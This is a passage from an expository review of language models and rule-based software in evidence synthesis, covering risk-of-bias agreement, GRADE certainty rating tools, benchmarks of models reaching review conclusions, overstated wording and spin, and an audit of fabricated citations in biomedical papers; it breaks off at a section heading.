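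With three possible ratings, kappa also depends on how much credit a near miss gets. For the overall ratings by Claude 2 and the Cochrane authors, kappa is 0.04 with no partial credit, 0.11 if a one-step disagreement counts half as much as a two-step one, and 0.22, the published value, if it counts a quarter as much. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues point out that four people using RoB 2 in an earlier study reached only 0.16, below Claude's 0.22. But the human figure is a Fleiss' kappa, which normally gives no partial credit, so the closer comparison is with 0.04. In a follow-up study, people reached 0.42 after agreeing on written instructions for their topic.

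In the ROBINS-I comparison, Gemini's overall agreement is 40%, but its AC1 is 0.67. AC1 without partial credit can never exceed raw agreement, so partial credit may also explain this discrepancy.

The choice of risk-of-bias tool also matters. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, an early, much-cited test from 2024, found substantial accuracy with a modified version of Cochrane's older tool. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues note that it covered 30 trials from three reviews and allowed only two ratings, low and high. Even so, the F1 score was below 0.50 in some domains, including missing data and selective reporting.

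### What happens when a high-risk trial passes as low-risk

A meta-analysis gives a biased trial as much weight as a sound one of the same precision, and reviewers correct for this only when they compare high-risk with low-risk trials. If a language model fails to flag a high-risk trial, reviewers won't correct for its bias, and the trial will count fully toward both the estimate and the certainty rating.

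Suppose two of the 12 trials in the kidney stone review are at high risk of bias and together carry half the weight. The other ten give a risk ratio of 0.95, or 10 fewer stones per 1,000 people, which is below the panel's threshold of 20. The two flawed trials give 0.59, and all 12 together give 0.75, or 50 fewer. Reviewers who recognise the two trials as high-risk will see that the results differ and use only the other ten. If a model rates both trials as low-risk, the reviewers have no high-risk group to compare with the rest, so they keep the estimate of 50 fewer and don't rate down for risk of bias. A model with 53% sensitivity would miss both trials about 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47), or more often if they share a flaw that it tends to miss.

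The outcome can also depend on how the team treats "some concerns", the rating Claude 2 gave to 17 of the 22 high-risk trials. A team that groups this rating with low risk would miss nearly all 22.

Judging risk of bias too strictly also does harm. Gandhi and colleagues warn that it could lower the certainty of evidence without good reason, and a panel might then make a conditional recommendation where a strong one was justified. But a person can find these errors by checking only the trials that the model rated high-risk, whereas finding the high-risk trials it missed requires assessing all the others.

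## GRADErater: rating the certainty of evidence by explicit rules

After judging each trial's risk of bias, reviewers use GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence, a step that depends heavily on trained judgement. The GRADE Working Group, the international network that maintains the method, is developing official software for this step, GRADErater (GRADE Rating Automation Through Enhanced Reasoning). Its first version applies written decision rules.

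### An official tool awaiting approval

Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, give seven principles for the tool: compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight, use of decision rules, ease of use, understandability and continuous improvement. Some of these can conflict. An interface with few questions is easy to use but may rely on default settings that a transparent tool would make people look at.

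The team wrote rules for each GRADE domain from official GRADE sources, and GRADE experts validated the rules. They cover pairwise meta-analysis, which compares one treatment with one alternative, and network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has tested against each other. A first version of the tool is online, and the team is evaluating its rules and user interface. After revising both, the team will present the tool to the working group, take comments from inside and outside the group, then seek formal approval.

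Generative AI comes later, along with versions in other languages and a link to GRADEpro, existing software for preparing GRADE tables. Cochrane's *GRADE Workshop*, a slide on the working group's AI plans, also mentions a user helper called GRADEbot and the use of language models to suggest and prioritise a guideline's questions and outcomes.

The experts' validation supports the claim that the rules follow the guidance, but it does not establish how often the resulting ratings match those of an experienced team. The guidance also changes, so anyone who reads an automated rating a few years from now will need to know which version of the rules produced it. For example, the working group has dropped its categories of "contextualization", which confused some users, and now refers simply to chosen thresholds or ranges (Hultcrantz, Schunemann and colleagues, 2025).

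### Where calculation stops

The most detailed published rules for rating the certainty of evidence are in Core GRADE, the simplified 2025 series for comparing two treatments. For each reason to rate down, these rules make it possible to separate what software can work out from what people have to decide.

| Domain | Software can calculate | People must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecision | Whether the confidence interval crosses a threshold, and whether the trials have enough participants | Which threshold matters to patients, and whether to rate down once or twice |
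| Inconsistency | I², the overlap of intervals, and how many trials fall on each side of the threshold | Whether the differences matter, and whether a subgroup explains them |
| Risk of bias | The share of weight from high-risk trials, and how far their results differ from the rest | What share is too much, and which way the bias would have pushed the result |
| Indirectness | Little beyond a list of differences in age, dose or follow-up | Whether the treatment would work differently in the panel's own patients |
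| Publication bias | Whether small trials show larger effects, and who paid for them | Whether something else explains the pattern |

Even the calculations depend on choices. When an effect looks implausibly large but its confidence interval does not cross the threshold, *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has reviewers compare the number of participants in the meta-analysis with the number that one well-planned trial would need. The calculation usually assumes that the treatment reduces the risk by 20% or 25%. If 200 in 1,000 untreated people have the outcome, the trial would need about 1,800 participants under the 25% assumption and about 2,900 under the 20% one. A meta-analysis with 2,300 participants would be large enough only under the first assumption.

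The rule for risk of bias has a similar gap. Guyatt and colleagues give two possible thresholds for when high-risk trials "dominate" the pooled estimate, more than 65% of the weight or at least 55%, so trials with 60% meet only the second. The direction of the bias can also matter more than the weights. In a meta-analysis of adding primaquine to malaria treatment, the trials were unblinded, but patients on the extra drug had no more side effects than the others. Clinicians who know that a patient is taking an extra drug tend to blame it for symptoms, so the lack of blinding should have made primaquine look worse. The reviewers therefore had good reason not to rate down the evidence, whereas a program that used only the weights would have done so.

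*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) assesses inconsistency mainly by looking at a forest plot, a chart of each trial's estimate and interval. It advises caution with I², which can be high when very large trials with narrow intervals all show a similar, worthwhile benefit. If the differences between trials do matter, reviewers ask whether a subgroup explains them, such as older patients benefiting more than younger ones. Software can test that statistically, but the explanation is much more credible if the reviewers proposed it, including its direction, before they saw the results, and software can't make up for a missing prediction afterwards.

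Indirectness is the hardest domain to reduce to a rule. Trials from 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19. Then the omicron variants spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised them poorly. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a World Health Organization panel decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence and made strong recommendations against the drugs. The trials and the pooled results had not changed, so a program that recalculated the rating from the same data, without knowledge of the virus, would have left it where it was. The University of Porto's *INDIRECT* project aims to develop an instrument that makes such judgements more transparent and reliable.

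Reviewers can also disagree about publication bias. Statistical tests for missing trials need at least ten studies and can give both false positives and false negatives. Small trials may show larger effects for other reasons, such as being more biased or having staff who followed the treatment more closely.

### When two weaknesses overlap

The five domains partly overlap. Some risk-of-bias tools contain items that belong under imprecision or indirectness in Core GRADE, so a reviewer who uses these tools can penalise the same flaw twice.

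A harder case appears in Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of replies to users' questions. A reviewer asked how many levels to take off for imprecision when two large trials with 2,950 participants gave a risk ratio for death of 0.88, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. The interval includes the possibility of no effect, so the answer is at least one. The reply leans towards two, because a 13% increase in deaths is a serious possibility. But if the evidence has already lost a level for another weakness, taking off two more would make it very low. A reviewer who thinks "low" describes the evidence better could then take off only one for imprecision.

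The rating for imprecision can depend on the rating for risk of bias, even when the confidence interval is the same. A program that scores each domain separately and adds up the deductions can't reproduce this dependence. It could show the reviewer the total, prompt them to check whether the deductions overlap, and let them adjust the deductions if they give a reason.

### One result, four thresholds

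The choice of threshold has the clearest effect on a rating. Guyatt and colleagues compare thresholds of zero, 5 and 10 deaths per 1,000 using a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, in which treated patients had 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 (interval 6 to 52 fewer). The table adds a threshold of 35 and assumes that the evidence has no other weakness.

| Smallest reduction that counts, per 1,000 | Claim the reviewers rate | Does the interval cross the threshold? | Certainty | Statement for readers |
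|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Steroids reduce deaths | No | High | Steroids reduce deaths |
| 5 | The benefit is important | No | High | Steroids have an important benefit |
| 10 | The benefit is important | Yes | Moderate | Steroids likely have an important benefit |
| 35 | The benefit is unimportant | Yes | Moderate | Steroids likely have little to no benefit |

At a threshold of 10, the interval includes both important reductions and smaller ones, so the reviewers rate down the certainty. At 35, the estimate of 29 falls short of the threshold, so the reviewers instead rate the claim that the benefit is unimportant. The last two rows have the same certainty but support nearly opposite conclusions, a difference that would be lost in a database that stored only the word "moderate".

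The arithmetic is correct in every row, but no sensible panel would call 29 lives per 1,000 unimportant. If the same figures described short-lived headaches, a threshold of 35 might be reasonable.

The threshold can also affect the strength of a recommendation. If the steroid trials also had a serious risk of bias, the certainty in every row would drop by one level. A threshold of 5 deaths per 1,000 would then give moderate certainty, and a threshold of 10 would give low certainty. Panels generally reserve strong recommendations for moderate or high certainty, so the choice between these thresholds could determine whether they can make a strong recommendation.

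The panel should choose the threshold. Guyatt and colleagues want it to reflect the values of patients or the public, and they note that review authors may prefer to leave it to guideline developers, who usually consult more people. The panel would do best to set it before seeing the pooled result. Otherwise a member who favours steroids can argue for a threshold of 5 instead of 10, and the software will rate the certainty "high" without showing that this preference affected the rating. GRADErater or a similar tool could show how the rating depends on the threshold by calculating it across a range of values. For the steroid trials, certainty is high for any threshold below 6 and moderate from 6 up to 52. The claim reverses at 29.

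The assumed risk without treatment matters as much. In the kidney stone example, the certainty of an important benefit was moderate with an untreated risk of 200 per 1,000 and a threshold of 20. With an untreated risk of 40 per 1,000, the interval is only about 2 to 16 fewer stones, which is entirely below the threshold, so the reviewers would have high certainty that the benefit is *unimportant*. Choosing the source for the untreated risk is therefore part of the judgement.

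### URSE and other routes

Tools for this work are still at an early stage. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (2026), a scoping review in *BMC Medical Research Methodology*, found 20 studies of 12 tools, half of them experimental and dependent on human oversight. Its search ended in February 2025, two months before the URSE results were published.

URSE is an open-source program that applies an algorithm to an adapted version of GRADE. In *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), its developers compared its ratings with human ones for 115 Cochrane reviews. The ratings agreed 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 34% agreement.

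| Component | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecision (number of participants) | 97% | 0.94 |
| Risk of bias | 73% | 0.70 |
| Heterogeneity (I²) | 90% | 0.90 |
| Quality of the review's own methods | 98% | 0.99 |

If errors in the four components were independent, URSE would get all four right for about 62% of reviews, which is close to the overall agreement. With perfect risk-of-bias judgements, the figure would be about 86%. This calculation is rough because two errors can cancel out, but it suggests that most of the disagreement comes from risk of bias, the component that needs the most judgement. URSE also rates imprecision by counting participants, without considering what benefit matters to patients. Its developers advise against full automation because GRADE depends on subjective judgement and context.

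Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, divided the work between people and rules differently. In two living network meta-analyses, people judged each study's risk of bias and indirectness, and decision rules combined those judgements with measures of heterogeneity to suggest a certainty rating. Two reviewers then looked at the forest plots and confirmed or changed the rating. The suggested and final ratings matched for all 292 comparisons with a single study. For the 82 comparisons with more than one study, 96% of the overall ratings matched, so the reviewers changed about three.

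These figures are much better than URSE's, but the task was easier. People had already made the hardest judgements, and there can be no inconsistency between studies when there is only one. The reviewers also saw the suggested rating before giving their own, which may have drawn them towards it. A second group rating without the suggestions would show how large this effect was. Even so, the study is good evidence that software can combine the inputs once people have supplied them.

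The Core GRADE authors are building an AI instrument of their own for comparisons of two treatments. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, expects it to need a great deal from the reviewer, who must specify:

- the question and the source of the untreated risk
- the threshold for each outcome
- a fixed-effect or random-effects model
- the point at which high-risk studies dominate
- the subgroups to test, and which of them should benefit more

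Guyatt adds that the AI will have to justify its key decisions so that someone who understands the method deeply can check them. GRADErater is intended to have official status and, unlike the other tool, also covers network meta-analysis. If both tools reach users, the same evidence could receive two different GRADE ratings, and readers would have to compare the tools' settings to find out why.

A language model could also read a review and propose a rating without such rules. It could consider written details that a formula ignores, such as a change in the virus or an unusual group of patients. The evidence from related tasks is mixed. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvidenceGRADEr, a language model trained to predict GRADE judgements, had an F1 score of 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency,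 where reviewers are supposed to weigh the whole forest plot. The paper also describes two studies in which language models rated guideline quality more generously than people did, in one of them by 22 to 60 percentage points depending on the domain.

Repeatability is another concern. Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues, several of whom also work on GRADErater, trained GPT-3.5 to judge the methods of systematic reviews, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. When they ran the same reviews 60 times, 11% of the reviews received inconsistent answers. Fixed rules with fixed inputs would have given no inconsistent answers, though 11% is a small share for an old model answering yes-or-no questions. The plan for GRADErater is to start with rules and add generative AI later, which keeps the repeatable part separate. A language model could then collect the facts for a judgement on indirectness, for example,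 while the rules and the reviewers determine the rating.

### How far human raters agree

All of these tests treat human ratings as the reference standard, but trained people don't always give the same rating. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* reports a reliability of 0.66 for two raters in one group and 0.72 in another, where 1 would be perfect. With four raters, reliability rose to 0.84 and 0.79. Discussing the evidence and agreeing on a joint rating did not improve it. Ratings made with GRADE were still significantly more reliable than intuitive judgements.

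This limits what agreement with people can show. If a team gives the best possible rating for 85% of outcomes, a program that was always right would agree with the team on only 85% of them. A program that agreed on 95% would have to share at least two thirds of the team's mistakes. Some of URSE's 37% disagreement may therefore come from mistakes by the Cochrane authors. To find out how much, researchers would need to have a second human team rate the same reviews without seeing the published ratings, then compare how often the program and the second team each match those ratings.

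High agreement between raters is not enough either. In *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability*, researchers randomly assigned raters to use GRADE or a new system, CHIMERAS, on 100 Cochrane reviews. Those using CHIMERAS agreed more, which is an advantage only if their ratings are also sound.

### Transparency or false precision

Supporters of explicit rules can point to disagreements between trained raters. If two teams reach different ratings without explaining their reasoning, a reader can't tell whether they disagreed about the facts, the threshold or the number of levels to take off. With explicit rules, the reader can find the exact point of disagreement and see what would follow from the other choice. Living guidelines benefit most because the same rule applies when new people take over the ratings or a new trial arrives, so a changed rating should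 reflect changed evidence.

Critics can point to how much the rules leave out. Certainty is a matter of degree, not four steps, and *Core GRADE unpacked* (Colunga-Lozano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the new series' emphasis on treating both the individual domains and the overall rating as continuous scales. A cut-off of 55% or 65% of the weight is a convention, but once software has applied it, close calls and obvious ones produce the same output, and a panel may mistake the result for a measurement. The replies from Clarity Research go further, treating it as a basic principle that ratings should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts". They advise experienced reviewers to recheck how they applied the domains if a rating seems too high.

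That advice protects against absurd results, such as rating the evidence from a single tiny trial as high certainty because its confidence interval happens to exclude no effect. It also lets reviewers choose a rating first and then find deductions to justify it. Rules make this easier to notice, as long as the software keeps its original suggestion when someone overrides it. A team could then count its overrides. If nearly all of them raise the certainty for treatments the panel already favours, there is reason for concern. If they cluster in one domain, the rule for that domain probably needs work.

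On balance, there is a strong case for rules when people supply the inputs and can see them, but not when a default setting replaces their value judgement. A tool that required someone to enter a threshold, with a reason, before it rated imprecision would avoid the worst of the false precision and add only a few minutes' work.

### A record of the judgement

A table that gives only the final rating and a phrase such as "rated down for imprecision" is not enough for a later team to repeat or challenge the decision. For the steroid example, with invented details about the panel, a fuller record might look like this:

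| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Steroids prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia |
| Threshold | 10, chosen by the panel and its patient members before they saw the pooled result, with their reason |
| Evidence | 29 fewer deaths (6 to 52), with the list of trials, their weights and risk-of-bias ratings, the source of the untreated risk and the search date |
| Rule | Interval crosses the threshold, so rate down one level; name and version of the rules |
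| Suggested rating | Moderate |
| Final rating | Moderate; no overlap with another domain |
| Who decided | Two named raters, who gave their own ratings before seeing the suggestion |
| What would change it | A threshold below 6, or a new trial that narrows the interval |

The entry on who decided should show whether the person reached the rating independently or accepted the software's suggestion, because only an independent rating is a second opinion. When a rater overrides the suggestion, the record should include the suggested rating, the new one, and the reason, with the passage or result that supports it. If a language model supplied any of the inputs, the record should also include the model's name and version, so that the team can find every rating that depended on it when the supplier replaces it.

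## Language models asked to reach the conclusions of published reviews

After reviewers pool the results and rate their certainty, someone has to write the conclusion. A language model can get this wrong even when it has the right studies. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models the studies behind individual findings in Cochrane reviews and comparing the models' conclusions with the reviewers'.

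### The MedEvidence questions

MedEvidence is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) with 284 questions from 100 reviews. Three annotators picked out single findings from the reviews' abstracts and turned each into a question about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. A model had to choose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means that they had too little to analyse. For example, the correct answer to a question about the risk of cholera two years after two doses of a vaccine, compared with placebo, is "lower".

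The models received only the studies relevant to that finding, as full text where the licence allowed it and as abstracts otherwise. The annotators kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis, and they excluded reviews of more than 12 studies. The models therefore didn't have to search for or screen studies, and they had fewer to read than many guideline questions involve.

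The answer categories mostly don't distinguish hedged conclusions from firm ones. If a review concluded that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the correct answer was "lower", just as it was for "reduces". A model could get such a question right without assessing how certain the evidence was.

### Scores, and the trouble with uncertain effects

The 2026 version of the paper covers 25 models. DeepSeek V3 did best with 62.4% of answers correct (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Three clinicians with the same material and about ten minutes per question averaged 72%. They answered only 20 questions each, so their lead over the best model could be due to chance. The clinicians' errors suggest that some answers were hard to reach from the material provided.

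Within a model family, accuracy rose substantially between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but hardly at all beyond that. Further training on medical text did not improve accuracy in any comparison and usually lowered it. Formatting partly explains this, because an answer counted only if it exactly matched one of the five options, and one medical model, OpenBioLLM 8B, never produced a valid answer. Polzak and colleagues report that another, HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, gained almost 25 percentage points when it received only abstracts. Long documents therefore seem to have been a bigger problem for that model than medical content.

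Models were less accurate when the certainty of the evidence was lower, and least accurate when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose that answer and often chose "no difference" instead. One question that every model got wrong was based on a single trial comparing daily coronavirus testing with isolation for school contacts. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", but the reviewers had called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. A panel that accepted "no difference" could choose the cheaper policy, when it might have asked for another trial if it had known the effect was uncertain.

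Polzak and colleagues also found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's answer, and 41% when none did. They take this as a sign that models lack scepticism towards individual studies. However, they had DeepSeek V3 decide whether each study agreed, by answering the question from that study alone. When a question has only one study, this is nearly the same task as the main test, so part of the gap comes from the method.

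Telling the models to note each study's design, population and level of evidence before answering helped some of the weakest ones but lowered DeepSeek V3's performance by nearly 20%.

All these models are now old, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models on the same questions. Newer tests are harder because the model has to find the studies itself. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), eight models and research agents answered questions from Cochrane reviews, with software blocking access to the reviews. The best agent, o3-deep-research, had an F1 score of 0.337 for the individual facts in its conclusions. That score also reflects failed searches and omitted facts, so it isn't comparable with the 62%. The benchmark's website, SciConBench, adds the latest models from seven laboratories every month and reports that a high proportion of conclusions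 contradict the Cochrane review on at least one fact.

A newer model is not necessarily much better at judging the quality of evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-5 classified it correctly for 38.8% of questions based on systematic reviews, compared with 32.1% for the much smaller GPT-4o mini.

### Counting trials instead of weighing them

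A summary can describe every study accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. One MedEvidence question compares two ways for untrained bystanders to give CPR: continuous chest compressions, or compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference in survival to hospital discharge, and a model concluded that there was none. But pooling the trials narrowed the confidence interval and showed significantly better survival with continuous compressions, with a risk ratio of 1.21 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

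Counting can also make weak evidence look strong. Another question was about the risk of an inflammatory reaction when people with HIV and a fungal infection start antiretroviral drugs early. One of two studies found a significantly higher risk, and the model answered "higher". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were very few events, and because diagnosing the reaction is subjective and the people doing it knew who had started early.

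A related error is counting one trial several times, which can happen because a large trial may produce separate articles on its main results, longer follow-up and subgroups. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and four small open models for this error, and concluded that a model can recognise reports of the same trial and still give them too much weight. Review teams avoid the problem by linking all reports to their trial before the analysis. Ordinary statistical software can then weight the trials, so the model only has to describe the pooled result.

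### Going beyond the people studied

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a claim: dropping the limits on whom it covers, moving from the past to the present tense, and turning a finding into advice. In one trial, a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, and omitted the 26-week duration and the comparison with placebo.

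The table gives the share of texts with at least one broad claim, for 100 medical abstracts and the summaries of them.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made broad claims more likely for every model here except Claude. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced them. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

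These rates include some mild changes, such as a summary stating that coffee "does not" cause more premature heartbeats where the abstract said it "did not". GRADE's standard statements are also general claims in the present tense (e.g. "drug A probably reduces the risk of another stone"). But reviewers write them only after judging whether the trials apply to the panel's patients, whereas a model summarising a single abstract may broaden the claim without that judgement.

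### Repeating the investigators' favourable wording

Trial reports often contain spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite a finding that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when the trial's main result is not significant. They tested 22 models on 30 such abstracts from cancer trials and on versions of the same abstracts that earlier researchers had rewritten without spin.

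In one trial, adding a new technique to a standard examination of the cervix did not significantly increase the detection of precancerous changes (21.8% against 19.9%, p = 0.143). The original abstract emphasised women with mildly abnormal test results, among whom the difference was significant in a one-sided statistical test, and called the increase clinically meaningful. On a scale of 0 to 10, GPT-4o mini rated the likely benefit to patients as 7 when given the original abstract and 3 when given the rewritten one.

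Across all models, spin raised the benefit rating by an average of 3.38 points. In an earlier study, clinicians and researchers rated the spun versions of the same abstracts only 0.71 points higher. The rewritten abstracts sometimes included additional results, so part of the difference between versions may be justified, but that applies to the human ratings too.

When asked to recognise spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yun and colleagues therefore tried warning the models about spin, or having them look for it before rating the benefit. They also repeated the experiment on 150 abstracts from other specialties, with GPT-4o writing the versions without spin.

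| Safeguard | Extra benefit points due to spin, cancer trials | Other specialties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Model receives its own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Model receives the correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Model looks for spin, then rates the benefit | 1.14 | Some reduction |

Looking for spin first takes little effort and helped in both sets, though less in the second. Without a safeguard, the spin also carried over into plain-language summaries. Three models, but no human readers, rated the benefit after reading only these summaries. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original cancer abstract had contained spin.

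A review team that extracts and pools the results is partly protected from the investigators' wording, because only the results enter the meta-analysis. But that wording can still influence the review if someone asks a model to draft the discussion from the trial abstracts.

### The missing "may"

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested whether models' wording matched the certainty of the evidence. The scoring required a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" or "likely" for moderate, "may" or "might" for low, and "very uncertain" for very low. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, searched the literature to answer 65 questions from recent Cochrane reviews. In the main test, they could find and read the review each question came from, and usually did.

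Wording was the most common fault for all four models, with failures in 19% to 33% of answers. The failure rate was 48% when certainty was low and 10% when it was high. In 92% of these failures, the answer also gave a certainty level that was correct or only one step off, so a reader might find "low certainty" in one line and an unqualified claim in another. Of the 639 answers for which the model had read the review, 114 (18%) still overstated the finding.

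Another language model did the grading. No physician has checked its grades yet, but a second grading model found almost the same failure rate. Nearly half of the overstatements were plain claims of "little or no difference", which some readers might accept. The test included none of the leading commercial models.

Suppose the findings table for the kidney stone review contains these two rows:

| Outcome | Placebo, per 1,000 | Drug A, per 1,000 | Difference (95% interval) | Certainty |
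|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another stone within three years | 200 | 150 | 50 fewer (12 to 80 fewer) | Moderate |
| Serious side effects | 10 | 12 | 2 more (4 fewer to 13 more) | Low |

In GRADE's standard wording, drug A *probably reduces* the risk of another stone and *may make little or no difference* to serious side effects. A model instead writes, "Drug A reduces the risk of another stone (150 against 200 per 1,000) without increasing serious side effects (12 against 10 per 1,000), and patients should be offered it." All four numbers are correct, so a checker who only looks them up in the table will approve the sentence.

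To catch the problem, the checker splits the sentence into claims and compares the strength of each with the certainty rating for that outcome.

| Claim | Certainty the wording implies | Certainty in the table | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces the risk of another stone | High | Moderate | "Probably reduces" |
| Does not increase serious side effects | High | Low | "May make little or no difference to" |
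| Patients should be offered it | – | – | Delete, because the panel makes the recommendation |

The second correction matters most, because low certainty about side effects normally rules out a strong recommendation. A panel member who reads only the model's sentence would not know that the certainty is low.

A single line about low certainty at the end would not fix the summary, because readers couldn't tell which claim it applied to. The checker should also compare the population, comparison and follow-up with the review question, since a claim can be correctly hedged with "may" and still cover too many people. In a living review, the table has to be current. One model in Gumus's test relied on a 2020 Cochrane review and reported low certainty, although the current review rated it as high.

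Software could do a first pass by searching for words such as "may" and "probably", but it might misjudge indirect phrasing. When two language models independently classified the strength of wording in 20 of Gumus's transcripts, the kappa for their agreement was only 0.40.

### Writing from the findings table

If a model writes from a structured table instead of the articles, it doesn't have to pool the results itself and isn't exposed to the investigators' spin. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes the closest test of this approach, a two-year research programme in which AI systems wrote nine narratives of tables from six reviews. Every narrative had fewer than two errors per study. The narrative of the largest table had 0.2 errors per study, but the table covered 100 studies, so the narrative contained about 20 errors. Quality scores ranged from 0 to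 22, and anything up to 14 counted as high quality, so at least one narrative missed that threshold. Evaluators rated all but one of the narratives as good or medium.

The programme's abstract does not identify the AI systems or their developers, so readers can't tell from it whether the evaluators had a commercial interest in the result. It also doesn't separate wrong numbers from overstated conclusions, though a single omitted "may" might matter more to a guideline panel than 20 rounding errors.

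The table can also be incomplete. In the same programme, AI extraction captured a median of 92% of the data, and less in studies with non-significant findings, so even a narrative that matched the table would carry that bias.

A team may not need a language model to write the main findings. GRADE's standard statements follow a fixed pattern, so ordinary software could choose "probably" or "may" based on the certainty column. People would still have to write the parts that no single row contains, such as how 50 fewer stones compare with a poorly known risk of side effects.

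## Invented references and fraudulent studies that reach guidelines

A summary can match its findings table exactly and still rest on evidence that does not exist. A language model may have cited an article nobody wrote, or the review may have included a trial that someone invented and published.

### An audit of 2.5 million papers

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* on how often biomedical papers cite articles that do not exist. They audited 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive. According to HealthDay (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had an identifier from PubMed, the main database of biomedical articles. The team checked only those, leaving out the other 23%.

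CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Software looked up each identifier in PubMed and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and compared the record with the details in the citing paper.
2. Where the two did not match, a series of filters removed likely false alarms, such as abbreviated titles.
3. The team searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of them had the article, the reference counted as fabricated. If the article existed under another identifier, it counted as an ordinary error.

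The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Some reports give 4,406, apparently with two digits swapped.)

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of the year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

From 2023 to early 2026, the number of fabricated references per paper rose about 14-fold, and the share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold. Of the papers with fabricated references, 91% had only one or two.

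The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged were probably false alarms. If these were spread evenly over all the papers, they would account for 1.5 per 10,000, which is more than a third of the 2023 figure but very little of the 2026 one. Removing them would then make the rise look steeper.

Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the system missed. It may have missed many, because an article that does not exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, and the audit could find it only where a person or program had attached a wrong identifier. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane called the findings "serious" in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), but added that the letter leaves out many details of the method.

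Review articles had a higher rate than other papers, 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000. These figures seem to count affected papers, because the audit's overall average is 11.4 affected papers per 10,000 but 16.4 fabricated references. A longer reference list is more likely to contain a fake, so reviews could have a higher rate even if each reference were no more likely to be invented. In an interview with Lin (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, Topaz gives long lists as one reason for the higher rate and adds that authors often use AI to gather and summarise literature. The review articles presumably include narrative reviews, whose authors choose what to cite without a systematic search.

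When the team ran the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. Some were only weeks old, but others had been public for up to three years. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. Opinions differ on what journals should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue for retracting any paper with an invented reference. Topaz would retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions, and might otherwise accept a correction.

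### Whether AI caused the rise

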